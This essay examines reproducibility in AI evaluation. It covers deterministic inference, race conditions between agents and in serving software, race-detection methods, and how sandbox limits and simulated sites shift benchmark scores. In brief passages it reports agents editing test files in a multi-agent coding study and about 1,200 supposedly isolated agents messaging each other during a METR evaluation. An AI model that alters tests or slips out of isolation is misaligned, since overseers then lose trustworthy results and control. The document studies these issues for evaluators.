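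To test HEAL, the researchers used 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and three chips: NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI300X. They counted how often a model's answer differed from its answer in FP32 on an H100. For BF16, this rate averaged 8% to 17% across the three chips, depending on the model. HEAL reduced it to 0.06% to 0.10%. Because these figures compare each format with FP32, they don't directly measure how often two BF16 services would disagree.

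HEAL took a little over twice as long per token as BF16 on Qwen3-14B. A simpler version, which keeps the values passing between layers in FP32 and does the multiplications in FP16, took only 8% to 14% longer and reduced the share of changed answers to between 1.2% and 2.4%. That could suit an operator who wants fewer differences between chips but doesn't need to eliminate them.

| Method | What it keeps the same | Hardware in the speed tests | Cost |
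|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Every token at any load, on the same hardware and software | NVIDIA H200 | 24–46% more time with the faster attention libraries |
| LLM-42 | Every token of the selected requests at any load, on the same hardware and software | NVIDIA H100 | 2% less throughput with one selected request in 11, more as the share rises |
| LayerCast | Almost every answer, across loads and chips | NVIDIA A100 and H100, AMD MI300X | 4.4 to 13.1 times the time per token, and a larger KV cache |
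| HEAL | About 99.9% of final answers, across loads and chips | NVIDIA A100 and H100, AMD MI300X | 2.1 to 2.2 times the time per token, with about 1% more memory |

The timings come from different models and workloads, so small differences between the rows mean little. The methods' different guarantees matter more. HEAL makes changed answers rare but doesn't guarantee identical text, so an evaluator can't treat every discrepancy as a sign of a bug.

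### What identical computation leaves out

If the test and the live service both use batch-invariant kernels, and the prompt, settings, hardware and software are the same, a refusal that the evaluator recorded at a batch size of one will recur at any load. The evaluator therefore no longer has to search for a batch size that changes the answer.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), however, reports identical results from standard kernels only after fixing the GPU model, the engine and its version, the supporting software, the quantisation method and the number of GPUs sharing the work. Even then, batch size affected the results. Neighbouring sizes such as four and five occasionally gave the same result during decode, but less often for longer texts. Batch-invariant kernels remove the dependence on batch size, but the other conditions still apply. A service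 that moves some traffic to a different chip, or updates its engine after the test, can no longer guarantee identical results.

Even on supported hardware, the guarantee depends on the software working as intended. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by a software engineer writing as monishver11, describes a vLLM test that checks whether ordinary and speculative decoding produce the same text, as they should with batch invariance switched on. The test passed on other hardware but failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chips, which the engineer attributes to a failure of batch invariance. Operators therefore need to check that batch invariance holds on the machines they use.

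A deterministic service can be consistently wrong. Ollama's default repetition penalty would lower a model's mathematics scores just as much if every run were identical. An evaluator who used a deterministic mode only for testing could also miss a bug in the live service's faster kernels. When the live service uses the same mode, determinism helps engineers find bugs, because they can reproduce a bad answer instead of waiting for the same batch to recur.

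Making the computation identical controls only the model's part of an agent's work. If a search returns a different page, or a command finishes too late and produces an error, the model receives a different prompt and can take a different action, even without any numerical difference. Fixing the order of addition can't make tools respond with the same timing in the test and in deployment, or stop other agents from changing a shared file.

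### Sampled answers and fixed seeds

Joshi and colleagues' objection still applies if an evaluator uses a deterministic mode to record only one greedy answer per prompt. Gond and colleagues raise the related concern that many uses of a model benefit from varied answers, so a service shouldn't impose determinism on every request.

The answer to both concerns is to make the random choices repeatable without removing them. LMSYS does this in SGLang with a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random choices. For each possible next token, the engine uses the seed to generate a number *u* between 0 and 1. It then chooses the token with the highest value of

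*z* / *T* − ln(−ln *u*)

where *z* is the token's raw score and *T* is the temperature. Over many seeds, this selects each token as often as the model's probabilities say it should. The same prompt and seed always give the same answer, while different seeds can give different ones. vLLM's deterministic mode also supports seeded sampling.

An evaluator can therefore run each prompt with many seeds. If a harmful answer has a 1% probability, 299 independently chosen seeds give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The evaluator can then give the developer a seed that produced the harmful answer, so that the developer can reproduce it exactly. The evaluator can also use the same seeds to compare two versions of the software, because any changed answer must come from the change in software and not from a new random draw. But if the developer modifies the model and that seed no longer produces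 a harmful answer, such answers may still be just as common, so the evaluator has to run many seeds again.

In deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless the request specifies another. A tester who sent the same prompt 100 times without changing the seed would get 100 copies of one answer, even at a high temperature. The tester could easily mistake this for evidence that the model is consistent, but the copies would contain no more information than a single run.

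### Whether large providers serve this way

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best evidence that a large developer has adopted this approach. The company says it built batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for both training and inference, "with minimal performance overhead". It uses two kernels for decoding to limit that overhead, and it replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix library because that library can't guarantee batch invariance.

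This weakens the argument that identical computation is too slow for a large model. But the report is the company's own account, and building such kernels doesn't commit the company to returning identical answers from its public service. A service would also have to keep its hardware, software and settings the same, or tell users when they change.

DeepSeek's stated reasons are mostly about development: reproducible training, easier debugging and exact agreement between training and inference. This agreement is especially important in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers with an inference engine and then learns from them in separate training software. If the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities, the model is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch led to a collapse in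 performance partway through training. Making the computations identical prevented the collapse, as did a statistical correction.

Outside DeepSeek, there is little evidence of deterministic serving at scale. In January 2026, Gond and colleagues wrote that deterministic inference was largely confined to debugging and verification. SGLang's documentation now lists production among the uses of deterministic inference, but that doesn't show that operators have turned it on.

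An outside evaluator can look for signs of nondeterminism in a hosted service by sending the same prompt with the same settings at different times of day. If the answers differ, the service isn't repeatable for users, although the cause could be a software update or a different chip instead of the batch. Matching answers are weaker evidence, especially if they are short. In He's experiment, an evaluator who requested only 100 tokens would have received 1,000 identical answers even though the service wasn't batch-invariant.

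## Failures that appear only when things run at the same time

Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of a chip's arithmetic, but not the order in which users, agents and servers read and change shared data. Some orders can cause a failure even when every program works correctly by itself.

### How two correct agents can lose a change

Suppose a shared file records that a shop has made 10 refunds today, and two agents each process one more. Each agent reads the number and then writes back a number one higher. The first agent's steps are R1 and W1, and the second's are R2 and W2. Because each agent has to read before it writes, these four steps can happen in six orders.

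| Order of steps | Numbers written | Final count |
|---|---|---|
| R1, W1, R2, W2 | 11, then 12 | 12 (correct) |
| R2, W2, R1, W1 | 11, then 12 | 12 (correct) |
| R1, R2, W1, W2 | 11, then 11 | 11 (wrong) |
| R1, R2, W2, W1 | 11, then 11 | 11 (wrong) |
| R2, R1, W1, W2 | 11, then 11 | 11 (wrong) |
| R2, R1, W2, W1 | 11, then 11 | 11 (wrong) |

In the last four orders, both agents read 10 before either writes, so the file ends up one refund short. Database engineers call this a lost update. A test that lets one agent finish before the other starts can produce only the first two orders, so repeating it will never reveal the fault.

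Longer tasks can be interleaved in many more ways. Two agents with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders, only two of which are serial. Many of the others may be harmless, so engineers usually require serializability instead of a serial order. This means the result must match that of some serial order. A final count of 12 meets this standard, but 11 doesn't because no serial order produces it.

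The six orders aren't equally likely, because the odds depend on how long each agent waits between reading and writing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a language model may spend seconds or minutes reasoning between the two, while the tools it uses act in milliseconds. Suppose two agents start at random moments within the same five minutes, and each writes 30 seconds after it reads. One of them will lose its update about 19% of the time. For two ordinary programs that write 10 milliseconds after they read, the figure is about 0.007%. A race that almost never occurs between ordinary programs could therefore be common among agents, provided they share something.

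### Races in the serving software

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on Monday 20 March 2023 because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The company's account traces the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user data from a cache, a fast temporary store. To save time, the library kept a pool of open connections to the cache and reused them. The fault occurred in four steps:

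1. The server sent a request for one user's data over a connection from the pool.
2. The server cancelled the request before collecting the reply.
3. The connection went back into the pool with the reply still waiting in it.
4. The server used the same connection for another user's request and collected the first user's reply.

Usually the second user just saw an error, but if the leftover reply matched the type of data the server expected, the server treated it as valid. At 1 a.m. that Monday, a change to OpenAI's servers caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made the fault more likely. OpenAI says that 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in one nine-hour period may have had billing details exposed, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. It believes the number of people whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low.

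Tests of the language model could not have found this, because the model was working normally. A test of the servers could have found it with just two requests, if the tester cancelled the first at the right moment and sent the second from a different account. With only one account, the leftover reply would belong to the same person and might look correct. OpenAI patched the library and added a check that data from the cache matches the user who asked for it. This check can catch the same kind of mix-up whatever causes it.

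Serving engines also have race conditions. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs from the public records of five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. They attributed 39, about 4%, to the handling of concurrent workers. In one llama.cpp bug, a sampling method that adjusts itself as it writes kept its current setting in a variable that all the workers shared. This would have worked correctly with a single worker, but with several, one user's text could affect how the engine chose words for another.

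This 4% is not the share of live-service failures that races cause. The researchers left out bug reports that were still open, because their cause is often unclear. Races are hard to reproduce, so they may be over-represented among those reports. Users may also never report a fault that makes one answer slightly odd. I know of no published figure for how often races occur in a large provider's live service.

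The same pattern can occur in software that stores conversations. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services built on language models, includes a store that reads a conversation, waits for the model's reply and then writes the conversation back. If two turns overlap, the second write can silently erase the first turn. In the catalogue's demonstration, heavy concurrency reduced the measure of preserved conversation history by 72%. The demonstration is a short script written to show the fault, so it is weak evidence of how often real services lose turns.

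Heavy load can cause failures that aren't races. In another outage, a cache that OpenAI used to check users' credentials became largely unresponsive when parts of it failed under high load, and up to 70% of GPT-4 API requests failed. Rate limits can cause similar failures. *Your Eval Harness Runs Single-User. Your Agents Don't*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, cites a report of nine agents that used up GitHub's limit of 5,000 requests an hour in 22 minutes, although each agent could complete its task alone. The figure is second-hand, but the arithmetic is plausible. A tester can reproduce this failure by sending enough requests in any order, whereas a lost update appears only when operations happen in a particular order.

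### Agents that share files and systems

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a race condition between two agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines. A faulty update had left three services with a bad software image, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary release (a trial copy that later receives a little live traffic) of one of these services.

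Agent A listed the services before the canary existed, so it planned to repair only three. At 4.5 seconds, agent B read the service's current image, which was still bad, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. Agent A began its repairs at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. If the agents had run one after the other, either B would have copied the repaired image or A would have found the canary and repaired it too, depending on which went first.

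The two agents never wrote to the same object, so a rule against editing each other's files would not have helped. The error occurred because the information each agent read had gone out of date by the time the agent acted on it. A more capable model would not necessarily have done better, because each action was reasonable given what the agent had seen.

Lyu and colleagues ran the same task with several forms of coordination.

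| How the agents ran | Time | Canary's image |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 seconds | Good |
| Together, without coordination | 31.8 seconds | Bad |
| With locks on anything an agent has read or written | 53.1 seconds | Good |
| Freely, but restarting an agent if its information had changed | 63.7 seconds | Good |
| With CoAgent, which tells an agent when something it has read changes | 32.8 seconds | Good |

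Locks caused a deadlock, in which each agent waited for the other, and the system had to restart agent B. The fourth method discarded about 32 seconds of B's work. With CoAgent, B learned that the image had changed and corrected only that.

This was one of ten pairs of tasks in the study, and the researchers ran each pair ten times with a budget DeepSeek model. Without coordination, the agents reached a correct result in only 13% of runs. The researchers took the first task in each pair from one of two existing agent benchmarks. Tasks in those benchmarks never compete for the same object, so the researchers wrote the second task to cause a conflict. The 13% is therefore a success rate for tasks that conflict, and it can't be used to estimate how often conflicts would occur in ordinary work.

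If an operator uses locks in the live service, the result should match some serial order, so testing both serial orders gives much better evidence of how the service will behave. But across the ten pairs, agents using locks were only 1.04 times as fast as agents run one at a time, so the operator would lose almost all the benefit of running them together. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast, but it produced wrong results in about 5% of runs, when an agent misjudged whether a change mattered to its task.

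#### Programming tasks that pass separately

Coding agents often work on separate copies of a program, which someone later merges. They can't overwrite each other's changes while they work, but each can still rely on code that another is changing. In an example from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), one agent adds a cache of prices to a shop's software and another adds a way to change many prices at once. The second agent writes new prices to the database without clearing the cache. Each change works alone, but once both are merged, a customer may see a price of 100 after the shop has lowered it to 80.

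*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested 155 pairs of programming tasks. In 85 pairs, the two tasks required incompatible edits to the same code, although a developer who knew about both could satisfy both. One agent using Claude Opus 4.8 solved 62% of these pairs when given both descriptions, while two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, solved 16%. In the other 70 pairs, the two pieces of code had to fit together, and success fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two. Each agent's code usually passed the tests for its own task, so testing the tasks separately would usually have missed these failures.

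Only part of this drop comes from working at the same time. When the agents took turns on the same code, they succeeded in about half the cases, which suggests that dividing the information between two agents by itself lowers success. Letting the agents message each other recovered only a small part of the loss. They often discussed the right subject but read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. *CooperBench* (2026), with more than 600 tasks, also found that pairs of agents had success rates 30% lower on average than the same agents doing both tasks alone.

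These benchmarks select tasks that are likely to conflict. Xia and colleagues also looked for conflicts in 417 pairs of real changes to the web framework Django. They ran the same tests on each agent's code alone and then on the merged code, and counted only failures that appeared after the merge. They found one such failure in 834 runs. On tasks they built around 12 real Django functions, they found 105 in 108 runs.

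The low figure may be too reassuring, because people had already reviewed the original Django changes and probably made them compatible. The high figure comes from changes the researchers designed to break something. The rate for agents' unreviewed work could be almost anywhere between the two. Xia and colleagues say that measuring it would require records of agents' work before review.

The researchers' first attempt also shows how easily a tester can find conflicts that aren't there. They tested each agent's code only on that agent's task, but tested the merged code on both. If one agent's code broke the other task's test by itself, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like a conflict. Some agents had also edited the test files. Nearly all the apparent conflicts disappeared when the researchers removed those edits and ran every test in every condition.

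#### How often agents collide

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures researchers describe as poor communication are really concurrency problems. They cite an audit that attributed 36.9% of failures in multi-agent systems to misalignment between agents, and list stale information as the underlying cause. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) instead treats misalignment as a separate class of failure, and says that races are largely missing from such audits because current benchmarks don't make agents compete for shared data.

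The second view seems more cautious. An agent that ignores a colleague's message might do so even if they took turns, so the 36.9% can't all be counted as evidence of races. To find out how much of it can, researchers would have to rerun the failed tasks in serial order and count how many still fail.

Putting agents in separate containers doesn't guarantee that they stay apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describe about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged messages during an evaluation.

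### Code that passes its tests and still contains a race

Models also write programs that do several things at once. An ordinary test runs such a program a few times and checks the result. If each thread (a sequence of steps that can overlap with others) has little work to do, the first may finish before the second begins, so the test accidentally checks a serial run.

*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program under every possible order of its threads, up to a set limit. The study asked 23 models to solve 115 concurrency problems. Of the 2,645 programs from the models' first attempts, 1,366 compiled. The tool found races in 77 of these and deadlocks in 68, together about 11% of the programs that compiled. GPT-5 did best, solving 89 of the 115 problems, but six of its programs had races and two had deadlocks.

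Besides the 145 faulty programs, another 23 never started a second thread, although the task required it. Most of those 23 used thread-safe data structures, so a reviewer who only looked for the right components might have approved them. The study didn't run ordinary tests on the same programs, so it is unknown how many of the 145 would have passed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

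#### Races on GPUs

GPU kernels run thousands of threads at once, and developers increasingly use models to write them. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) examined 2,638 machine-written kernels from a public collection, all of which had passed its creators' own checks. They ran each kernel five times on the same input and compared the results byte for byte. The results differed for 126 kernels, about 5%.

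Differing results suggest a race but don't prove one. Some kernels deliberately let threads add to a total in whatever order they arrive, and rounding then changes the last digits. *RESOLVE* (2026) found that only one of the 100 kernels in its test set did this with floating-point numbers. If Shah and Shrestha's collection is similar, many of the 126 may have real synchronisation faults, but their audit didn't determine the cause.

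Matching results don't rule out a race either. If a race changes the result in 1% of runs, five runs will miss it about 95% of the time. Some races never change the result. *LARK* (2026), a system that tries to prove kernels correct, rejected a kernel adapted from the open-source project llm.c because one thread read a number while another could be writing it. The kernel then discarded that number, so no test of its output could have revealed the race. The race is harmless in the current code but could become a fault if a developer later used the number.

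*SentryWard* (2026) describes a kernel with a more serious fault, a race that corrupts the output under some thread orders but not others. For this kind of fault, a proof is better evidence than repeated tests. When SentryWard succeeds, its proof covers every thread order for a given kernel and configuration, if its model of the chip is accurate. A service that uses many input sizes would need a proof for each configuration.

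### How testers search for races

The simplest method is a load test, which sends many requests at once. Most load tests measure speed, so a tester looking for races also has to check that each answer is right and went to the right person. The post on tianpan.co suggests starting 50 agents within a tenth of a second, because a steady stream of requests misses faults that need a sudden burst. It also recommends giving the agents different customer identities, then making a request as one customer for something similar to what another has just received.

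The agents in a load test have to share the same caches, connections and stored data, which evaluations normally keep separate. The test system also has to be similar in size to the real one. Even a good load test doesn't control the order of events, so a thousand runs on the same machine with little else running may repeat the same few orders.

#### Detecting a race in a run that worked

A race detector can find a fault even when the run produces the right answer. Tools such as ThreadSanitizer record each thread's use of memory, along with the locks and signals that force one thread to wait for another. If two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing forces an order between the two accesses, the tool reports a race.

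The detector can still catch the fault only if the program reaches the faulty code with the right input. *KernelArmor* (2026) notes that some GPU races depend on the input and can escape standard tools. The tester also has to choose the right kind of detector. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a race in the Firefox browser that produced no warning from AddressSanitizer, even though the test ran the relevant code. AddressSanitizer detects invalid use of memory, so the lack of a warning did not show that the threads ran in a safe order.

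Detectors of this kind would also miss most races between agents. In the refund example, the file system could protect each read and write with a lock. The detector would then flag nothing, but the second agent could still overwrite the first one's update. To prevent this, the lock would have to be held from the read through the write.

#### Controlling the order

A tester can control which thread runs next instead of waiting for an unlucky order. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) describes a tool called CHESS that does this. CHESS runs a test repeatedly, using a different thread order each time. When it finds a failure, it can repeat the same order so that a developer can study the failure.

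Trying every order soon becomes impractical, so CHESS first tries those with few forced interruptions. The refund example needs only one, which pauses the first agent after it reads and lets the second finish before the first resumes. Two agents with ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders, but only 20 of these have at most one forced interruption. This approach works well if most bugs need few interruptions, but it will miss any that need more than the limit on interruptions allows.

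Burckhardt and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, choose orders at random in a way that guarantees a minimum chance of success. Their scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that is able to continue. At a few randomly chosen steps, it lowers the priority of the running thread so that another can take over. If a program has *n* threads and takes *k* steps in total, a single run finds a particular bug of depth *d* with a probability of at least

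1 / (*n* · *k*ᵈ⁻¹)

A bug's depth is the smallest number of ordering conditions that are enough to trigger it. A lost update has a depth of two, because each agent has to read before the other writes. With two agents and four steps, the guaranteed minimum chance of triggering the bug is 1/(2 × 4), or one in eight. The actual chance is one in four, since an update is lost whenever the scheduler switches agents between the first agent's read and write.

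With two agents and 20 steps in total, each run has at least a one in 40 chance of finding a bug of depth two, so 119 independent runs give at least a 95% chance of finding it. For a bug of depth three, the minimum chance per run falls to one in 800, and 2,396 runs are needed to guarantee the same 95%. That many runs is very manageable for a program that finishes in a fraction of a second. A newer system, *REINS* (2026), uses an AI agent to guide the choice of thread order.

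Deterministic simulation extends this control to a whole service. The tester replaces the clock, the network and the scheduler with simulated versions, and a single seed determines every delay and failure, so a run that fails will fail again with the same seed. The method can test years of simulated operation in much less time, but it finds only faults that the simulation can represent. A simulated cache, for example, would not have contained the faulty connection library from the ChatGPT incident unless the tester had included it.

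### Why looking for a race can make it disappear

Programmers call a bug that vanishes when they investigate it a "heisenbug". Suppose the second agent in the refund example usually reads the file one millisecond after the first, and each agent writes two milliseconds after it reads. The second agent reads before the first has written, so one update is lost. A developer then adds a line to the second agent's software to log its start time, which takes five milliseconds. The first agent now writes before the second reads, so the count is correct. When the developer removes the line, the fault comes back.

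Debuggers and race detectors can change the timing in the same way, because they slow the program down. A fault that comes and goes depending on whether debugging tools are on isn't necessarily a race, since Anthropic's compiler bug did the same. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping brief records in memory and saving them after the run. They can also exploit it by adding a delay between a read and a write, which makes the fault more frequent by giving another thread more time to interfere. A tool like CHESS largely avoids the problem because it chooses the order in which threads run, so their speed no longer matters.

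Explaining such a failure requires some record of the order in which operations ran, because the source code alone can't show what happened in a particular run. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026), an AI agent investigating database faults could read the whole program, about 406,000 lines, but the order of operations existed only in the running system. The agent's wrong explanations were consistent with the evidence it could see. The study concludes that access to information limited the agent more than its ability to reason did.

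### Which methods suit AI agents

An agent's run may take minutes and cost money, and the agent may behave differently each time. If each run takes five minutes, the 119 runs in the earlier example take about ten hours, and the 2,396 runs take more than eight days. Testing may still be feasible because the tester only has to count the tool calls that touch shared data. An agent may make only a few dozen such calls, while an ordinary program may take millions of steps.

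Randomness is a bigger difficulty, since the guarantee from Burckhardt and colleagues assumes that only the order changes between runs. An agent that samples its answers might read the shared file in one run and not in the next. Fixed seeds and a deterministic serving mode would help, as would replaying recorded answers. But once a change in order gives the agent different information, the recorded answer no longer applies and the tester has to run the model again.

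For this reason, testers should probably start with a few pairs of tasks that are likely to conflict, as Lyu and colleagues did, and control the order of their tool calls. The software between the agent and its tools can hold back one agent's write until the other agent has read the file. This lets the tester deliberately try all six orders of the refund example without changing how fast the model runs.

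The tester then needs a way to recognise failure. For each pair, Lyu and colleagues wrote rules that accept the result of either serial order and reject anything else. The tester also has to run each pair enough times, because a pair that succeeds in ten out of ten runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If agents sometimes fail when they take turns, the tester has to compare the failure rates with and without overlap before attributing failures to the overlap.

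Version numbers can detect some races without judging the result. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a race as two agents reading the same version of some data and both writing as if that version were still current. The server can check for this automatically during a load test. But it can only check reads it records, and Lyu and colleagues report that it missed 74% of reads in one of S-Bus's own tests. An agent that remembers a file from earlier in its work, or reads it through another program, leaves no record on the server. The check also can't tell whether a conflict matters, since the two agents may have made compatible changes.

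Exhaustive methods are best suited to the software that coordinates the agents. The S-Bus paper reports an exhaustive check of a simplified model of its system, which covered 20,763,484 states for three agents and used a reduced version for four. This is feasible because the simplified model includes only the rules for reading and writing, not the language models themselves. The check can show that the rules prevent a certain kind of lost update, but it can't show whether an agent will respond sensibly when the system refuses its write.

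Testers can also replace one or all of the agents with scripts that make a fixed series of tool calls. These runs take little compute, are repeatable, and should expose many faults in caches, files and permissions. Testers can then use the more compute-intensive runs with real agents to focus on the agents' decisions, such as whether they notice that their information is out of date.

### The case for running one thing at a time

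Serialised tests have advantages. If an agent fails with nothing else running, the cause must lie in the agent, its tools or its task, so a developer can investigate without checking what other agents were doing. If several agents share a test environment, one agent's mistake can make another fail, or one agent can find an answer that another left behind, and either would make the scores misleading.

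A serialised test is also needed to recognise a race. Xia and colleagues could identify a conflict only because they knew that each agent's code worked alone. Without that result, a failure in the merged program might have been one agent's mistake.

Ordinary mistakes also seem much more common than concurrency failures in the evidence so far. In Huang and colleagues' study, 1,279 programs didn't compile and 145 had a race or a deadlock. About 96% of the engine bugs that Liu and colleagues classified had causes other than concurrent workers. Neither study measures the harm from each kind of failure, and a race that shows one customer's data to another may matter more than hundreds of programs that don't compile. But an evaluator with a limited budget will usually find more problems by first testing each agent separately.

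Testers can also keep much of this simplicity while testing for races. They can run R1, R2, W1 and W2 in that order and lose an update every time. Running the steps one at a time makes the test as repeatable as any other serialised test. The update is lost because each agent's work is no longer done in one uninterrupted block. Engineers should be able to reproduce the canary fault and the ChatGPT fault in the same way, now that they know which steps to interleave.

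This approach works only for orders that someone has thought to try. It also can't reproduce a shortage of connections, an exhausted rate limit or a race between threads inside a GPU. The post on tianpan.co therefore recommends running the serialised tests on every change to the software, and running the slower, more expensive multi-agent tests each night or before merging a change.

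## How the sandbox changes what an agent can do

Even an agent that runs alone depends on the computer evaluators give it. The sandbox determines how much memory the agent's programs can use, how long they can run and which other machines they can reach. It may also contain simulated websites, software and customers. Any of these can change whether the agent completes a task or does something harmful, even when the model and its instructions stay the same.

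### Memory limits

Most sandboxes are containers, and one machine usually runs many of them. The machine's operator gives each container a guaranteed allocation of memory, which the machine reserves for it, and a hard limit, at which the machine kills it. Processor time has a similar pair of settings, but a program that reaches its processor limit usually just runs more slowly.

Suppose a task's recommended memory is 2 gigabytes. A program uses 1.5 gigabytes most of the time, but needs 2.2 for half a second while it unpacks a file. If the operator sets both the guaranteed memory and the hard limit to 2 gigabytes, the machine kills the container and the task fails. With a hard limit of 6 gigabytes, the program can use spare memory for that half second and continue.

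When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors mostly unrelated to the model. Anthropic had used each task's recommended resources as both the allocation and the limit, whereas the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed them temporarily.

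Anthropic measured the effect of resource limits by running the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. It reported error rates for three of them.

| Resources available | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

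Extra memory, up to three times the recommended resources, prevented crashes but did not clearly raise the score. Most of the agents that crashed under strict enforcement had not been on their way to a correct solution. Beyond three times, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but success rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that gain. Anthropic attributes the rest, more than 2 points, to agents being able to use methods that need a lot of memory.

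In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours these models, and two models could swap places on a leaderboard.

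Tight resource limits can lead a test to understate an agent's abilities, but a test without limits may overstate what the agent can do in a product that gives each user a small container. The size of the effect also depends on the tasks. Anthropic tried 227 problems ten times each from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software projects, and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

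Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the resource allocation and limit separately, with a gap large enough to prevent accidental crashes but too small to change the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources met both conditions. Anthropic also advises readers to distrust leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless they know the setups matched.

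The Terminal-Bench team has since fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in a May 2026 release. Eight of these had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Nine others depended on something outside the container that had changed since the team built the benchmark. The largest score improvement was 12.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the Opus 4.6 model. That figure reflects all the fixes, including corrections to misleading instructions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the resource limits.

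### Time limits

Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method for choosing resources and gives the agent eight hours for each task. Frontier models now rarely run out of time, so the remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the length limit. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and sometimes hit both the time and length limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

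An eight-hour limit makes sense for measuring what a model can eventually do, but someone who needs the work in 20 minutes could see a much lower success rate, especially from a model that writes as much as Sonnet 5.

When an evaluation has a time limit, traffic on the live service can also affect an agent's score, even if the model's answers stay the same. If each step takes 10 seconds, an agent can take 180 steps in half an hour. If heavy traffic slows each step to 15 seconds, it can take only 120. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day and suspects that traffic is the cause, but has not measured the effect. An evaluator could separate the effect of traffic from the model's own performance by counting steps as well as minutes.

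### Websites and tools that work too well

Evaluators often replace the internet with copies of websites, because real sites change. *WebForge* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for browser agents, cites a check in which 12% of the sampled tasks on real websites had expired within a year. Copies avoid this problem and let the evaluator repeat a test exactly, but they leave out faults that agents meet in ordinary use.

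*WAREX* (2025) criticises browser benchmarks for assuming a stable network and websites that never fail. When *WAREX* added faults to existing benchmarks, agents that had done well did much worse. A test in which every page loads can't show whether an agent would click "pay" twice after a page failed to load.

Tests on real websites can also leave out difficulties. *Back to Basics* (2026) used two such benchmarks, but first removed outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from its network. This reduced one benchmark from 643 tasks to 536 and the other from 300 to 280. The 20 tasks removed from the smaller benchmark came from nine sites that blocked the agents with checks for automated visitors. Removing these tasks is fair when comparing agents, because all of them would fail. But a customer's agent would also fail if it met the same check, so the reduced test overstates how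 often agents will succeed for customers.

Simulated tools can also respond differently from real ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 records of real use, half of them failures. A simulator built only from the tools' documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes and formats. An agent often chooses its next step from an error message, so it may recover from a failure in testing but not in deployment, or the reverse. A simulator built by exploring how the tools responded came closer to their real behaviour.

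### Sandboxes compared with real settings

Few studies have run the same agents in a sandbox and in a real setting. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious tasks on simulated websites, includes a small comparison with 70 similar tasks on real websites.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| On simulated sites | 48.3% | 36.8% | 3.4% |
| On real sites | 31.4% | 24.3% | 5.7% |

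The models ranked in the same order on the real sites, but the two better ones kept only about two-thirds of their scores. GPT-5's drop of 17 points is roughly three times the sampling error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o's apparent improvement means little, since 5.7% of 70 tasks is four successes. The main weakness of the comparison is that the real tasks were similar to the sandbox tasks but not identical, so they may simply have been harder. Many real sites also blocked the agents.

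*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by changing only the customer. It uses τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests for an airline or a shop while a second language model plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers.

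The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave all their details at the start, rarely seemed unsure of what they wanted, and, when the agent made a mistake, quietly changed course instead of complaining. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises the agent's success rate above what it achieves with real people.

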